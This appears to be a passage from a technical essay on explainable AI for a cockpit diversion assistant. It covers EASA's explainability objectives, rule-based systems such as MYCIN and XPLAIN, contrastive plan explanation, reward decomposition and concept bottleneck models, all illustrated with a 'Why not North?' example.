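EXP-15 requires the manufacturer to define when explanations will be available, taking into account how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the timing affects the operation. Explanation can begin as early as training. A pilot who has learned how the assistant works can often interpret a recommendation herself, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Training can also cover her airline's changes to the system, such as a preference for airports where the airline has engineers.

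During the operation, EASA would have the system explain some things before it acts. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs, and an unexpected change could startle them. The more an action concerns short-term tactics, the more the explanation should come before it. Strategic information that affects the rest of the flight can come while the system is acting.

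EASA lists four cases for explaining afterwards: the user asks, the manufacturer has a justified reason to postpone the explanation, the designers want to reinforce trust and keep the user up to date, or the situation is time-critical and EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation.

This timetable fits a system that acts on its own better than one that only recommends. The pilot asks "Why not North?" after the assistant has made its recommendation, so EASA's scheme counts the answer as an explanation given afterwards, on request. But the pilot has not decided yet. She needs the explanation before she commits to an airport, so one that arrives a minute after the recommendation may still be early enough.

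The statement about time-critical situations is sensible for some equipment. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the crew to climb or descend without explaining why, and they follow it because training has taught them what the command means and that hesitating is dangerous. The statement is harder to apply to an assistant that compares airports. EASA itself says, under EXP-13, that users in more time-critical situations need concise explanations, so they still need some explanation. EASA presumably has different degrees of urgency in mind, but it does not define the boundary between them.

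A pilot with no time for an explanation also has no time to check the recommendation, so a wrong recommendation is most likely to go unnoticed in these moments. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. It also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who gets "Divert South" with ten seconds to decide is formally the decision-maker, but she can do little except follow the recommendation.

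Designers can avoid some of these situations by having the assistant explain earlier. While the aircraft was still cruising towards its original destination, the assistant could have shown that the crosswind ruled out North. The pilot would then have already known the reason when the destination closed.

### South in ten seconds, in five minutes and after landing

The same recommendation could come with three quite different explanations. In this invented example, North is 40 miles away, South is 70 miles away, and the aircraft's crosswind limit is 30 knots. With ten seconds to decide, the pilot might see:

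> Divert South. North crosswind 36, limit 30.

This explains why the assistant didn't choose North and leaves out fuel, runways and every other airport. It also includes two numbers she may already know, which would let her spot an error immediately. In an even more urgent situation, EASA's guidance would let the manufacturer leave out the second sentence and give the reason later.

With five minutes, there is room for a comparison:

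A cockpit assistant that recommends South over North can explain that South is 70 miles away, has a crosswind of 12 knots, and would leave 55 minutes of fuel on landing. North is 40 miles away and would leave 60 minutes of fuel, but its crosswind is 36 knots, above the limit of 30. The tower reported the wind at North at 14:20, and the forecast was 27 knots. If the crosswind at North falls below 30 knots, the recommendation changes to North.

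Now she can see that flying to South uses only five minutes of fuel, and that the forecast and the tower disagree, so she may want to call the tower again. She also knows from the last line what to watch for on the way. Because that line is a prediction about the assistant's behaviour, it is much easier to test than a general statement that crosswind was important.

After landing, the crew could read a fuller account:

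> At 14:22, the assistant scored South at 7.4 and North at 3.1. Of the 4.3-point difference, crosswind contributed 4.8, runway 0.3, airport name 0.2 and distance −1.0. In a replay with a 29-knot crosswind at North, the assistant recommended North. Its training data included 9,400 diversions, 11 of them to North. All inputs stayed within the tested range.

The replay confirms the information the assistant gave the pilot in the air, at least for one wind speed. The scores would have been useless to her then, but she might have wanted to know that the training data contained only 11 diversions to North. This is a reason to be cautious about the assistant's assessment of that airport in any weather. The airline could cover it in pilot training so that she would not have to read it in a hurry.

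The assistant's choice of which factor to report matters more when the explanation is shorter. The five-minute version includes other figures that might make the pilot doubt a badly chosen reason, but when she has only one line and ten seconds, she has nothing to compare it with.

### When the assistant is out of its depth

A pilot can also benefit from knowing when not to rely on a recommendation. Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate a confidence level for its output, based on actual measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. Three further objectives cover monitoring the inputs (EXP-05), the outputs (EXP-06), and whether confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). EASA wants explanations to include the confidence level where needed.

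The input monitor compares the situation with the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer guarantees its performance. EASA specifies both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. A 35-knot crosswind and heavy snow may each be within range even if the assistant has never encountered them together, so a monitor that checks one input at a time would miss the combination. Elton's convex-hull warning could catch it. To detect a gradual shift in the weather over several years, the airline or manufacturer would have to look across many flights.

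A confidence figure is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the recommendations given with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be right. Calibration is difficult to establish for diversions, because if the aircraft lands safely at South, nobody learns how the landing at North would have gone. The manufacturer would have to rely on simulations, or on panels of experienced pilots who judge which airport was best. A network can also produce a high confidence figure for an input unlike anything in its training data, so the confidence monitor cannot replace the input monitor.

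EXP-04 covers only confidence in the output. EASA has no equivalent of Elton's separate confidence figure for the explanation. A pilot who sees "91 per cent" beside a recommendation and its reason could easily think the figure applies to both.

Under EXP-19, when a monitor detects unsafe operating conditions, the user should get the information in time to take corrective action. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' output. EASA does not prescribe the wording, but a single amber light for every problem would be a poor choice, because the right response depends on the problem.

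If the inputs are out of range, the pilot should know which ones, and that she has to compare the airports herself. The warning could read "Crosswind with heavy snow outside tested conditions. No recommendation." If confidence is low because South and North have nearly equal scores, the assistant can still show both and mark them as close. If the output is out of bounds, such as an airport with too short a runway, the assistant should withhold the recommendation and report a fault. These warnings are easier to get right than explanations because the monitors compare numbers with limits and don't have to translate the network's activations into human concepts.

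### From guidance to rules

All of these objectives come from Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, which EASA published in March 2024. EASA is now preparing the binding version. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a September 2026 news report, says that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it should cover the South assistant.

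Public comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, according to AVweb, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. AVweb also described a second proposal, meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, as still to come. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) had reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. A manufacturer designing a cockpit assistant during this period therefore had the Concept Paper's objectives and a draft of the general rules, but not the rules for its own part of the industry.

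EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says that the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that the draft still separates explanations for users from explanations for engineers and investigators. The post also says that the draft explicitly covers large language models and cautiously allows ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their task can be.

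That would be a significant change for pilots who want to ask questions in their own words. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, and EASA classes language models as hybrid AI, which it left for later. A language model can answer "Why not North?" fluently regardless of what produced the recommendation, so a means of compliance for EXP-17 would become more important.

### Assistants in development

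EASA's objectives leave much of the design open, and developers have started from different parts of a crew's work. AIR-DA, a digital assistant that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has evaluated, helps pilots follow instructions and clearances from air traffic control. The evaluation was part of the EU-funded project JARVIS and covered three phases of flight, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. One question behind the study was how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it sufficiently (DLR, 2025). EXP-13 leaves this to the manufacturer, and DLR studied it with pilots.

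An assistant that handles clearances can explain its proposals fairly easily, because it can point to the controller's instruction as their source. There is no such instruction for a diversion. DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System is closer to the South example, since it is meant to help airline crews choose between options when something goes wrong.

FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, takes its name from a decision routine that many airline pilots learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. AVweb describes it as software that helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. This structure is promising for answering "Why not North?", because North would already be among the options, with its risks beside it. The pilot would also read the information in an order she had practised.

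Kairós says that the software is meant to make its reasoning traceable to the crew and does not make operational decisions on its own. "Traceable" could mean that the crew can follow the calculation from the weather report to the ranking, or only that each option comes with reasons. In its pitch to investors, the company also claims that the system works with electronic flight bags, the tablets on which pilots carry charts and manuals, and that it has validated the system in its A350 simulator. EASA chose FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at its September 2026 conference, but that is not a certification.

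The Intelligent Sequence Assistant suggests to tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a runway. A controller could ask a contrastive question about any sequence, "Why this aircraft before that one?", dozens of times in a shift. Explanations on request suit this work better than automatic ones, because an explanation that a pilot would welcome once in a difficult flight would be a nuisance with every suggestion.

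### The pilots' position

Pilots' organisations want more than an explanation attached to a recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper published in December 2025 by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), argues that AI should present options and never a fixed outcome. It says the system should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them, and the pilot should choose and be able to override it. The abstract calls for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, and insists that humans keep full control and accountability.

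Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots in charge, particularly while manufacturers consider single-pilot aircraft, but there is also a safety case for their position. In *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, ECA calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and argues that an independent decision-maker helps flights cope with unpredictable conditions. A pilot who sees only "South" has less basis for an independent decision than one who sees South and North side by side.

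EASA's example of a Level 1B assistant provides "the optimised diversion option", in the singular. Under ECA and IFALPA's approach, the South assistant would have listed North from the start, with the crosswind next to it, and the pilot might not have needed to ask. Two or three airports would usually be enough, but even those take time to compare, and with ten seconds left the pilot might prefer a single instruction.

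## Answering "why" from rules, plans and itemised scores

A pilot who sees South and North side by side may still ask why the assistant ranks South first. This is easiest to answer if the assistant ranks airports using concepts she uses herself. If it applies rules about crosswinds and runways, for example, it can show her those rules. Engineers have built systems like this since the 1970s, starting in medicine.

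### Asking MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that its developers obtained from specialists. Under one rule, an organism was probably *Neisseria* if it was round and did not keep the violet dye in a Gram stain, a standard laboratory test. Each conclusion had a certainty score, in this case 0.8.

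MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that concluded something about identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. It stored every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has established and shows the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level, to the rule that uses the category to determine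 the organism's identity. HOW moves down, to show where a fact came from. When the doctor asks about one of the three facts, MYCIN cites another rule. When the doctor asks about the Gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN's developers didn't have to write these replies in advance. They built all the rules from a library of 60 components, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule it used into English. If programmers write explanations separately, they can change the program and forget to update the text. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its decisions, which made them faithful almost automatically.

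MYCIN could also answer some "why not" questions. If a doctor asked why it had not reached a certain conclusion, it found the rules that could have led to it and reported why they had not applied. A cockpit assistant could answer "Why not North?" in the same way, by finding the rule for recommending North and reporting that its crosswind condition was not met.

### The reasons behind the rules

The limits of these explanations became clear when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. MYCIN didn't need it to prescribe correctly, so a doctor could keep typing WHY and never reach it. Clancey adds that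 doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed.

MYCIN also could not explain its strategy. It checked whether an infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial because a rule's author had put the conditions in that order, but the program did not record the author's reason. It tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so there might be no medical reason why it asked about alcoholism before steroids.

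A rule that excludes airports with a crosswind above 30 knots doesn't show whether the limit comes from the aircraft or the airline. This matters because a pilot short of fuel may be willing to use a margin the airline added.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such programs to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He worked on an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its steps into English, but those steps included a lot of record-keeping and left out the medical reasoning. For example, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 without explaining why the patient needed less of the drug.

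Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. It started from causal facts about the heart and a set of general methods. One method was to look for anything that makes a drug's dangerous effects more likely, and to reduce the dose for patients who have it. XPLAIN searched the causal facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both make digitalis more dangerous, and added a check for each to the dosing program. When a doctor asked why they had to enter the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could therefore explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. If the doctor then asked the same about calcium, XPLAIN pointed out the similarity and gave a shorter explanation.

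Having to supply reasons also exposed an error in the old program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. This did not fit XPLAIN's general method, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the drug's removal from the body, which calls for a different correction.

XPLAIN could not justify its numerical constants, which it prompted the developer to supply. For example, it could show that it had multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because of high calcium, and explain why high calcium called for a reduction, but not why the factor was 0.8.

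Swartout also suggested that such systems could tell "white lies" by first describing an older, simpler version of the program. This might help a student learn faster, but it would be risky for a pilot, because a simplified account of how the assistant treats wind could lead her to expect the wrong recommendation near the limit.

### Turning a question into a query

In MYCIN, WHY meant only "Why do you want this information?" A pilot can mean several things by "why", so a system has to work out what kind of question she is asking and which alternative she has in mind. It can then compute the difference between its recommendation and that alternative, and select the part worth telling her.

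| The pilot's question | The alternative | What the system computes |
|---|---|---|
| Why not North? | North | What rules North out, or how it compares with South |
| Why South? | Not stated, so the system has to guess | How South compares with the likeliest alternative |
| What if the wind at North drops to 26 knots? | The same decision with a different wind | The whole recommendation again |

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about three scenarios, and 157 began with "why". About 90 per cent of the questions fitted one of seven contrastive patterns. The most common pattern, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action at all. Another 35 questions were about why it included one action rather than another, and 17 were about why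 it left an action out. The sample was small, and the researchers expected this result only where people already understand how the system represents the problem. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mostly how the system worked in general, and only later asked about individual decisions.

To answer "Why South?", the system has to guess which airport the pilot expected. The airport with the second-highest score is easy to find, but the nearest airport is probably a better guess, since a pilot would notice distance first. If the guess is wrong, she can name the airport she meant.

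### Running the planner again

Diverting a flight involves choosing an airport and a sequence of actions, which may include descending, holding, burning off fuel and joining an approach. Planning software searches for such a sequence, given a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal. Explaining the search would be little help to a pilot, because the software may have considered thousands of partial plans.

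Krarup and colleagues use the planner to explore the user's alternative and leave the search alone. Their system translates a question such as "Why not North?" into a constraint, in this case that the plan must end at North. It adds the constraint to the problem description, runs the same planner again, and shows the new plan next to the original. The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

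According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of explanation in systems that reason from explicit knowledge, the second plan may fail to reach a goal, or may reach it less efficiently. If the crosswind at North is above the limit and will stay there, the planner finds no acceptable plan, and the pilot learns that landing at North is impossible. If the wind is due to drop, the planner might find a plan to hold for 25 minutes before landing. The pilot can then decide whether the shorter distance is worth the wait.

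This also lets the planner answer "Why South rather than not South?" without listing every cause. It can forbid South and return the best remaining plan, although that plan may go to an airport the pilot never considered.

The user has to describe her alternative in the planner's vocabulary. If the planner has no action for landing on a military airfield, the pilot can't ask why the plan doesn't include landing on one. Krarup and colleagues note that a user may conclude that her own plan is better than any the planner produced, which would be a good outcome if she knows something that the planner's description omits.

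### Correcting the pilot's picture

Sometimes the pilot prefers North because she is mistaken about the situation. The quickest explanation is then to correct the mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats finding that correction as a search problem.

In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this thinks the robot is wasting time when it tucks in its arm. The explanation adds the missing fact that the robot needs its arm tucked to move, and the person then also sees the robot's plan as the best one.

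In general, the system has its own model of the problem and a second model that represents what the user believes. It looks for the smallest set of corrections *E* to the user's model *M* for which

*C*(π, *M* + *E*) = *C*\*(*M* + *E*)

where π is the system's plan, *C* is its cost, and *C*\* is the cost of the cheapest plan in the corrected model. When the two are equal, no other plan looks better to the user. Every correction has to agree with the system's own model, so the system cannot win the user over with a convenient fact that it has recorded as false.

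If the pilot has seen only the forecast of 27 knots for North, telling her about the tower's report of 36 is enough to make South the best choice in her model. The assistant doesn't need to mention anything she already knows, or any mistake in her model that doesn't affect which choice is best.

The shortest correction can stop working once the pilot learns more. Suppose the wind at North is stronger than she thinks but still within limits, and she also wrongly believes that South has a hospital nearby and a shorter runway than North. Hearing about the wind may be enough for her to accept South. If she then learns that South has no hospital, she may prefer North again until she is corrected about the runway. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can overturn, but it takes more time to absorb.

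*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) starts reconciliation from the question "Why this plan?" and requires that the plan end up as the best one in the user's model. When the pilot asks "Why not North?", South only has to be better than North, so the system may be able to give a shorter answer.

A bigger difficulty is finding out what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the system has the user's model in the same format as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the system can. Neither is likely in a cockpit under time pressure. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later empirical study with the same main title, says systems must learn people's models of tasks, which are hard to acquire. An assistant could start with the forecasts and charts it has shown the pilot, but it would not know what she had heard on the radio.

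*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities such as fuel with discrete choices such as which airport to use. No procedure can find the best plan in every case. This is less of a problem when the assistant compares a handful of airports with a standard route to each, since it can score every option and pick the best.

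### Itemising the score

Many systems choose by scoring each option, but a single total doesn't show the pilot why one option scored higher than another. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the total future reward of each action, such as 180 for South and 160 for North. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) trains the system to predict each type of reward separately. These predictions add up to the total, so subtracting North's from South's for each type answers "Why not North?" by showing how much each type contributes to the 20-point difference.

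| | Weather | Runway | Fuel | Medical care | Passenger handling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South minus North | +40 | +15 | −20 | −10 | −5 | +20 |

Five figures may be too many for a pilot in a hurry. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation", which begins with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages of South add up to

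*d* = 20 + 10 + 5 = 35

and weather alone contributes 40, which is more than 35. The answer is "weather". Even without the runway's 15 points, South would still win by 5.

Under this definition, the explanation also includes the disadvantages that show why every advantage in the set is needed. To find them, the system removes the smallest advantage from the set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh the rest. Here the set contains only weather, so removing it leaves nothing to outweigh, and one disadvantage is enough. The system picks the largest, extra fuel, so the full answer is "South has better weather, which outweighs the extra fuel".

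The pilot may also want to know how much the weather would have to change to reverse the choice. The other four items add up to −20, so the choice flips to North if South's weather advantage falls below 20. The word "weather" doesn't give her this threshold or show when the explanation itself would change. If the advantage fell to 30, South would still win by 10 points, but weather alone would no longer outweigh the 35 points of disadvantages, so the answer would become "weather and runway", with all three disadvantages beside it.

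These figures are meaningful only if the system learns them correctly. An earlier method trained each prediction separately, as if every later decision would aim only for that type of reward. In the cockpit, the fuel figure would be based on the most economical choice at every later step and the passenger figure on the smoothest, though the aircraft can follow only one route. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this method produced misleading explanations. In a simple grid game, the system kept walking into a wall beside a treasure because it predicted that it could collect some gold as well as the treasure.

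The method that they recommend updates every prediction on the assumption that the system will next take the action with the best total:

*Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) ← *r*ᶜ + γ *Q*ᶜ(*s*′, *a*⁺)

Here *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) is the predicted reward of type *c* for action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᶜ is the reward of that type the system has just received. The next situation is *s*′, *a*⁺ is the action with the highest total predicted reward there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The arrow means the system moves its old prediction towards the value on the right. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved the predictions become correct if the system stores a separate value for every situation and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a network they trained on the grid game came very close to the exact values.

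They also trained networks to land a simulated spacecraft. The task's designers had added small rewards for things like approaching the pad slowly, to help systems learn. Even near the ground, where the risk of crashing should have mattered most, the explanations mainly cited these added rewards. The networks landed safely, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed this. This shows that a faithful explanation can make a system look worse. The researchers aimed these case studies at specialists, and a pilot would find it harder to tell whether a strange reason was a fault.

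### Rules against a network for emergency landings

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, a 2026 comparison, tests whether using readable rules reduces accuracy in deciding where a pilot should land in an emergency. The researchers surveyed professional pilots online about which airport they would choose in various emergencies, then expanded the answers into 7,140 labelled scenarios. They trained a neural network and two learning classifier systems, which learn if-then rules from examples.

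| Model | Accuracy | Can a person read how it decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with ellipsoid conditions | 86.34% | Yes, with more effort |
| Neural network | 82.20% | Hardly |
| Rules with rectangular conditions | 78.33% | Yes |

A rectangular condition gives each factor its own range, such as a crosswind below 20 knots and a runway over 2,500 metres. An ellipsoid condition can make the ranges depend on one another, so that a stronger crosswind is acceptable on a longer runway. This matches how pilots weigh these factors, but it turns the rule into a formula over several factors at once. The most accurate model therefore had explicit rules, which supports Rudin's view, but the most readable model was the least accurate.

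Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, which are a weak measure of whether a decision is good. Pilots answering a survey at home may choose differently from pilots in an emergency, and nobody knows how their choices would have turned out. The researchers also labelled the expanded scenarios partly by their distance from the original ones. Ellipsoids are defined by distance from a centre, so this may have favoured the ellipsoid rules. A test on real diversions, or on scenarios that pilots labelled one by one, would be more convincing than a small gain in accuracy on these data.

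Clancey once labelled a printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought it would have been more accurate to say they represented what three particular doctors knew. Rules learned from a survey are similarly limited to the preferences of the pilots who answered it.

### Where the itemised reasons stop

An itemised score can be faithful and still leave out something important. If North's fire crew has gone home for the night, none of the five factors covers it. The pilot can see that the list has no entry for emergency services and take them into account herself. She can't see this gap if the assistant shows only "weather".

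The weights are harder to check, such as 20 points for fuel and only 10 for medical care. If a passenger has had a heart attack, medical care might deserve three times the weight, which would erase South's 20-point lead. The pilot would not learn this from the shortened explanation, which mentions only weather and fuel. MYCIN's certainty numbers had a related problem. Clancey found that they generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, so a doctor could not read 0.8 as a probability. The manufacturer of a cockpit assistant would have to document who chose each weight and on what evidence, and let the crew change some of the weights.

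Some considerations should not be weighted at all, because in a simple sum, good enough passenger handling could make up for an illegal crosswind. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes a mock-up of a diversion assistant that avoids this by proposing only routes that meet its safety conditions. It scores those routes on passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort". Six airline pilots who tried it understood the first two scores well but found the third harder to assess, so a label in plain English does not necessarily name a concept that pilots already use. The researchers recommend training on what each score is based on.

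Rules and scores also need inputs in human terms, which somebody or something has to supply. Nirenburg and colleagues demonstrate two simulated robots that search an apartment for lost keys. On-screen panels show the robots' reasoning, for instance that they need to know where the owner last saw the keys before they start searching. The panels do not explain the robots' movements, which depend on machine learning. The first step in recognising objects is also learned, so a robot could mistake a bottle opener for the keys and then reason flawlessly from that mistake.

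MYCIN's explanation could end at "You said so" because a person had read the Gram stain and typed in the result. An assistant that gets its weather from radar images has no such person to cite, so if the pilot keeps asking how it knows there is a storm over North, its explanation ends at the output of a neural network.

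## Neural networks that decide through named concepts

An assistant that recognises storms in radar images can still give the pilot reasons in her own terms if engineers build its network around those terms. They add a concept layer, which outputs a value for each human concept on a list, such as "storm over North". The network then computes its recommendation from those values. The pilot can read the values and change one to see what the assistant then recommends. Most later work on such networks starts from two designs, from 2018 and 2020.

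### A weighted sum whose weights change

A weighted sum is easy to read because each item adds a definite amount to the total. But fixed weights can't express the fact that a long runway matters more on a wet day. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, therefore used a neural network to set the weights afresh for each input. Their model computes

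*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ θ(*x*)ᵢ *h*(*x*)ᵢ

where *x* is the input, *h*(*x*)ᵢ is the value of concept *i*, and θ(*x*)ᵢ is the weight of that concept for this particular input. The values and weights together are the explanation.

The formula guarantees very little by itself. Suppose the only concept is "airport open", which has the value 1 for every airport on the list. The score is then the weight times 1, so the weight is the score, and the network that produced it is as opaque as before. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prevent this by adding a stability penalty during training:

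ℒ_θ = ‖ ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)ᵀ *J*ₓʰ(*x*) ‖

The first term measures how the output changes when the input changes slightly. *J*ₓʰ measures how the concept values change, so the second term measures how the output would change if the weights stayed fixed. When the two terms nearly match, the weights describe how the network behaves near this input. The "airport open" trick fails this test because the score changes while the concept value never does.

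Engineers choose how much weight to give the penalty. On images of handwritten digits, the largest weight reduced accuracy from 99.11 to 98.7 per cent. The explanations became much steadier than those of LIME and SHAP. In one test, adding a little noise to an image changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but changed the post-hoc explanations considerably.

In the digit experiments, the network learned its own concepts, which had no names. A further penalty made the concept values retain enough information to reconstruct the image. To find out what a concept meant, a person had to look at the training images in which its value was highest. One concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. A pilot cannot study past flights to work out what a concept means while flying. However, the design also allows engineers to supply concepts that experts have defined.

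### Starting from the names

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and label the training examples with them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *g* turns the input into concept values and *f* turns those values into the prediction *ŷ*. Nothing else reaches *f*, which is why they call it a bottleneck. Engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its label.

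Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: *g* learns to predict the concepts, and *f* learns from the true labels. In use, *f* receives the estimates from *g* instead.
- Sequential: *g* learns first, and *f* learns from its estimates, so *f* can adapt to the errors in them.
- Joint: both learn together, by minimising the error in the final prediction plus λ times the error in the concepts.

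These networks were tested on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Design | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Concepts as a separate output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

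The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it made the bird predictions worse. The concept labels do not seem to have caused this, since the network in the last row learned from the same labels and was the most accurate on birds. However, that network predicted the concepts alongside the species rather than computing the species from them, so changing one of its concept values does not affect its decision. Elton found the same weakness in the lung-scan networks.

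### The pilot corrects the crosswind

Suppose the assistant has a concept layer and calculates South's lead over North as

3 × "crosswind above limit at North" + 1 × "North's runway wet" − 2 × "fuel low on reaching South"

Each concept value is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the concept is to apply. On this flight the values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so the lead is

2.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = +2.4

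and the assistant recommends South. When the pilot asks "Why not North?", it can point to the crosswind, which contributes by far the most. But she knows that the crosswind report is stale, so she sets the first value to 0. The lead becomes

0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

and the recommendation changes to North. She has now confirmed for herself that the recommendation depended on the crosswind value, using a version of the test that investigators run after a flight.

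However, a stale report leaves the crosswind uncertain, so she doesn't know that the value should be 0. If she entered 0.5, South's lead would be +1.2 and the assistant would still recommend it. North comes out ahead only if the value is below 0.1, so she should probably call the tower before entering 0. The assistant could help by displaying that threshold.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's estimates with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained network did best once all ten were correct, presumably because its second part had learned from true labels. One jointly trained network, whose training gave little weight to getting the concepts right, became slightly worse after correction. No radiologist took part, and the simulated corrections were never mistaken.

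A true correction can also make a recommendation worse if it removes an error that was offsetting others. Suppose the crosswind at North is within limits, its runway is certainly wet, and the aircraft will have plenty of fuel at South. The correct values are then 0, 1 and 0, which give South a lead of +1. The assistant first recommended South, changed to North when the pilot corrected only the crosswind, and would return to South if she corrected the other two values.

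Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how common this is. They trained networks on the bird photographs with 50 concepts at a time, plus a path that let other information through, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With an existing training method that aims for good predictions once every concept is correct, 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through a point where the average error was higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced this to 51.4 per cent and barely affected accuracy. The average harm was small even without the penalty, but a small average over thousands of photographs doesn't rule out a bad result on one flight.

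### Extra information in the values

In a strict bottleneck, the recommendation depends entirely on the concept values, so the explanation accurately describes the last step. It may still not be fully faithful, because a value labelled "crosswind above limit" may also carry information about something else, a problem researchers call leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. Their network had to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A network that used only this information could do no better than chance, 50 per cent, but theirs reached 69 per cent.

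The second part of the network had learned to use differences between one "no" and another. A concept value depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not a four", so it also reflects the digit's shape. Joint training could not have caused the leak, because the researchers had trained the concept stage first, without reference to whether digits were odd or even.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

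*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

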